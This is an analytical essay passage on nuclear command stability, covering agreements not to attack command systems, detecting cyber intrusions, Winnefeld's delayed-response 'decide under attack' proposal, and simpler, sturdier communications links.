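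AI could help inspectors search satellite images for launchers. But if it also makes leaders easier to find, fewer missiles would be enough to threaten them. The 24 missiles planned for Germany could not have disarmed Russia, but even 24 might be enough to threaten a list of command posts. Press expects accurate conventional missiles to make fixed, hardened command sites much more vulnerable.

Russia and the United States are not close to resuming arms control talks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in October 2026 that he saw no basis for doing so, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. In November, European diplomats were more willing to discuss limits on deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026).

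### Promises not to attack command systems

States could also promise not to use missiles, jamming or cyber attacks against one another's nuclear command systems. Two older agreements contain parts of this idea. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January.

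A similar list of command posts would show the enemy where to aim, but without one, the two sides might disagree about what the promise protected. They could start with equipment everyone can already see, such as early-warning satellites and large radars, and leave out hidden bunkers and mobile posts.

A promise not to attack nuclear command systems would most help states that fear an accidental attack on theirs during a conventional war. The attacker would have to spare sites that also direct enemy troops, and the defender could exploit this by moving its conventional headquarters into bunkers the promise protects. A workable agreement would therefore have to require states to separate nuclear from conventional command, which is expensive and makes the nuclear sites easier to recognise.

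Missile strikes on protected sites would be obvious, but only after the promise had failed. Cyber attacks are much harder to monitor, because an intruder who is only spying may have the same access as one preparing to switch a system off. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has planted malware in its network, and that a search would detect the malware, if present, 30 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the malware is there falls only to 41 per cent. If AI raised the detection rate to 90 per cent, a clean search would reduce that chance to 9 per cent.

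AI could therefore make such a promise easier to check, unless it also helps intruders to hide. But finding no intruders in a network today does not rule out a break-in during a crisis. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes talks about AI in the three countries' own arsenals, so a deal on that subject would still leave them free to attack each other's command systems. For now, such a promise would be useful mainly because it gives planners a reason to take command sites off their target lists, and no government could safely relax because of it.

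### Delaying the response

A leader whose retaliation would go ahead even if he were killed has less need to hurry or to give others general authority to launch in advance. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, bases his "decide under attack" proposal for the United States on this idea in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. On receiving a warning, the president could order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order.

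| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation follows | The United States starts a nuclear war |
| Give no order | Retaliation may fail if the president dies | Nothing happens |
| Order a delayed response | Retaliation follows hours later, even if the president is dead | The president cancels it |

Under the plan, the president could still launch at once if the evidence was certain. Bombers can already be recalled, but Winnefeld answers that they make up a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. He also says the plan differs from Russia's Dead Hand because the president would remain in control.

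Winnefeld's plan is closer than it looks to the automatic countdown that Soviet planners rejected. People would carry out the launch, but once the president had given the order, they would fire unless told otherwise. If communications failed in the hours after the order, a false alarm could end in war.

Winnefeld considers this danger minuscule because a false warning and an order would have to occur at the same time as the loss of either the whole command system or the president, with no successor at hand. But a single cause could produce several of these events. For example, an intruder who faked the warning might also block the recall.

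Even so, the recall would not have to be perfect. Suppose that a president who receives a false warning would launch at once 5 per cent of the time. With the new option she never launches at once, but she orders a delayed response half the time because it feels safer. The new option still reduces the risk of a mistaken war as long as the recall fails less than one time in ten. If the recall fails one time in a thousand, the risk drops from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The president could reduce the risk further by adding a condition from Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command, which required officers to confirm that a nuclear attack had occurred.

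The plan should reassure Russia and China as well as the American president, since a false alarm would be less likely to kill their citizens. The United States would lose little by waiting, apart from the land-based missiles that an attack might destroy. But foreign governments could not check whether a president would really use the slower option, and the plan does nothing against missiles that arrive without warning. An enemy that had really attacked would also want to forge the recall order, and AI might help it find a flaw in the equipment that authenticates messages. The plan suits a country with submarines at sea much better than it suits North Korea.

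### Sturdier communications

Better communications reduce the need for pre-delegation in every kind of attack, as long as a leader or successor survives to use them. They first reassure the state that has them, but rivals also benefit if fewer officers can launch on their own. The main drawback is the price, since the American command system will cost $154 billion over ten years. Even perfect communications also can't help a personal dictatorship if the ruler is dead and has allowed nobody to succeed him.

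A government could improve its communications and still leave its old delegations of nuclear authority in place. The United States did this for years, and no foreign government could have verified that the delegations had ended. Better communications may also worry a state's rivals. Press says that Pakistan, North Korea and Russia all rely on nuclear weapons to offset their adversaries' stronger conventional forces. Communications good enough to manage a limited nuclear war might make these countries more willing to start one.

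Simple retaliation requires a much less capable command system. Press notes that the system would only have to carry an order to strike targets chosen in advance, and a short message to hold fire would need no more capacity. A state could therefore build several plain radio links that do little else. They would contain less software, so they would have fewer flaws for an intruder using AI to exploit, and they would be little help in running a limited nuclear war. For a poor state that fears decapitation, such links would probably be a better investment than a machine that decides when to retaliate, and its enemies would have less reason to fear them.
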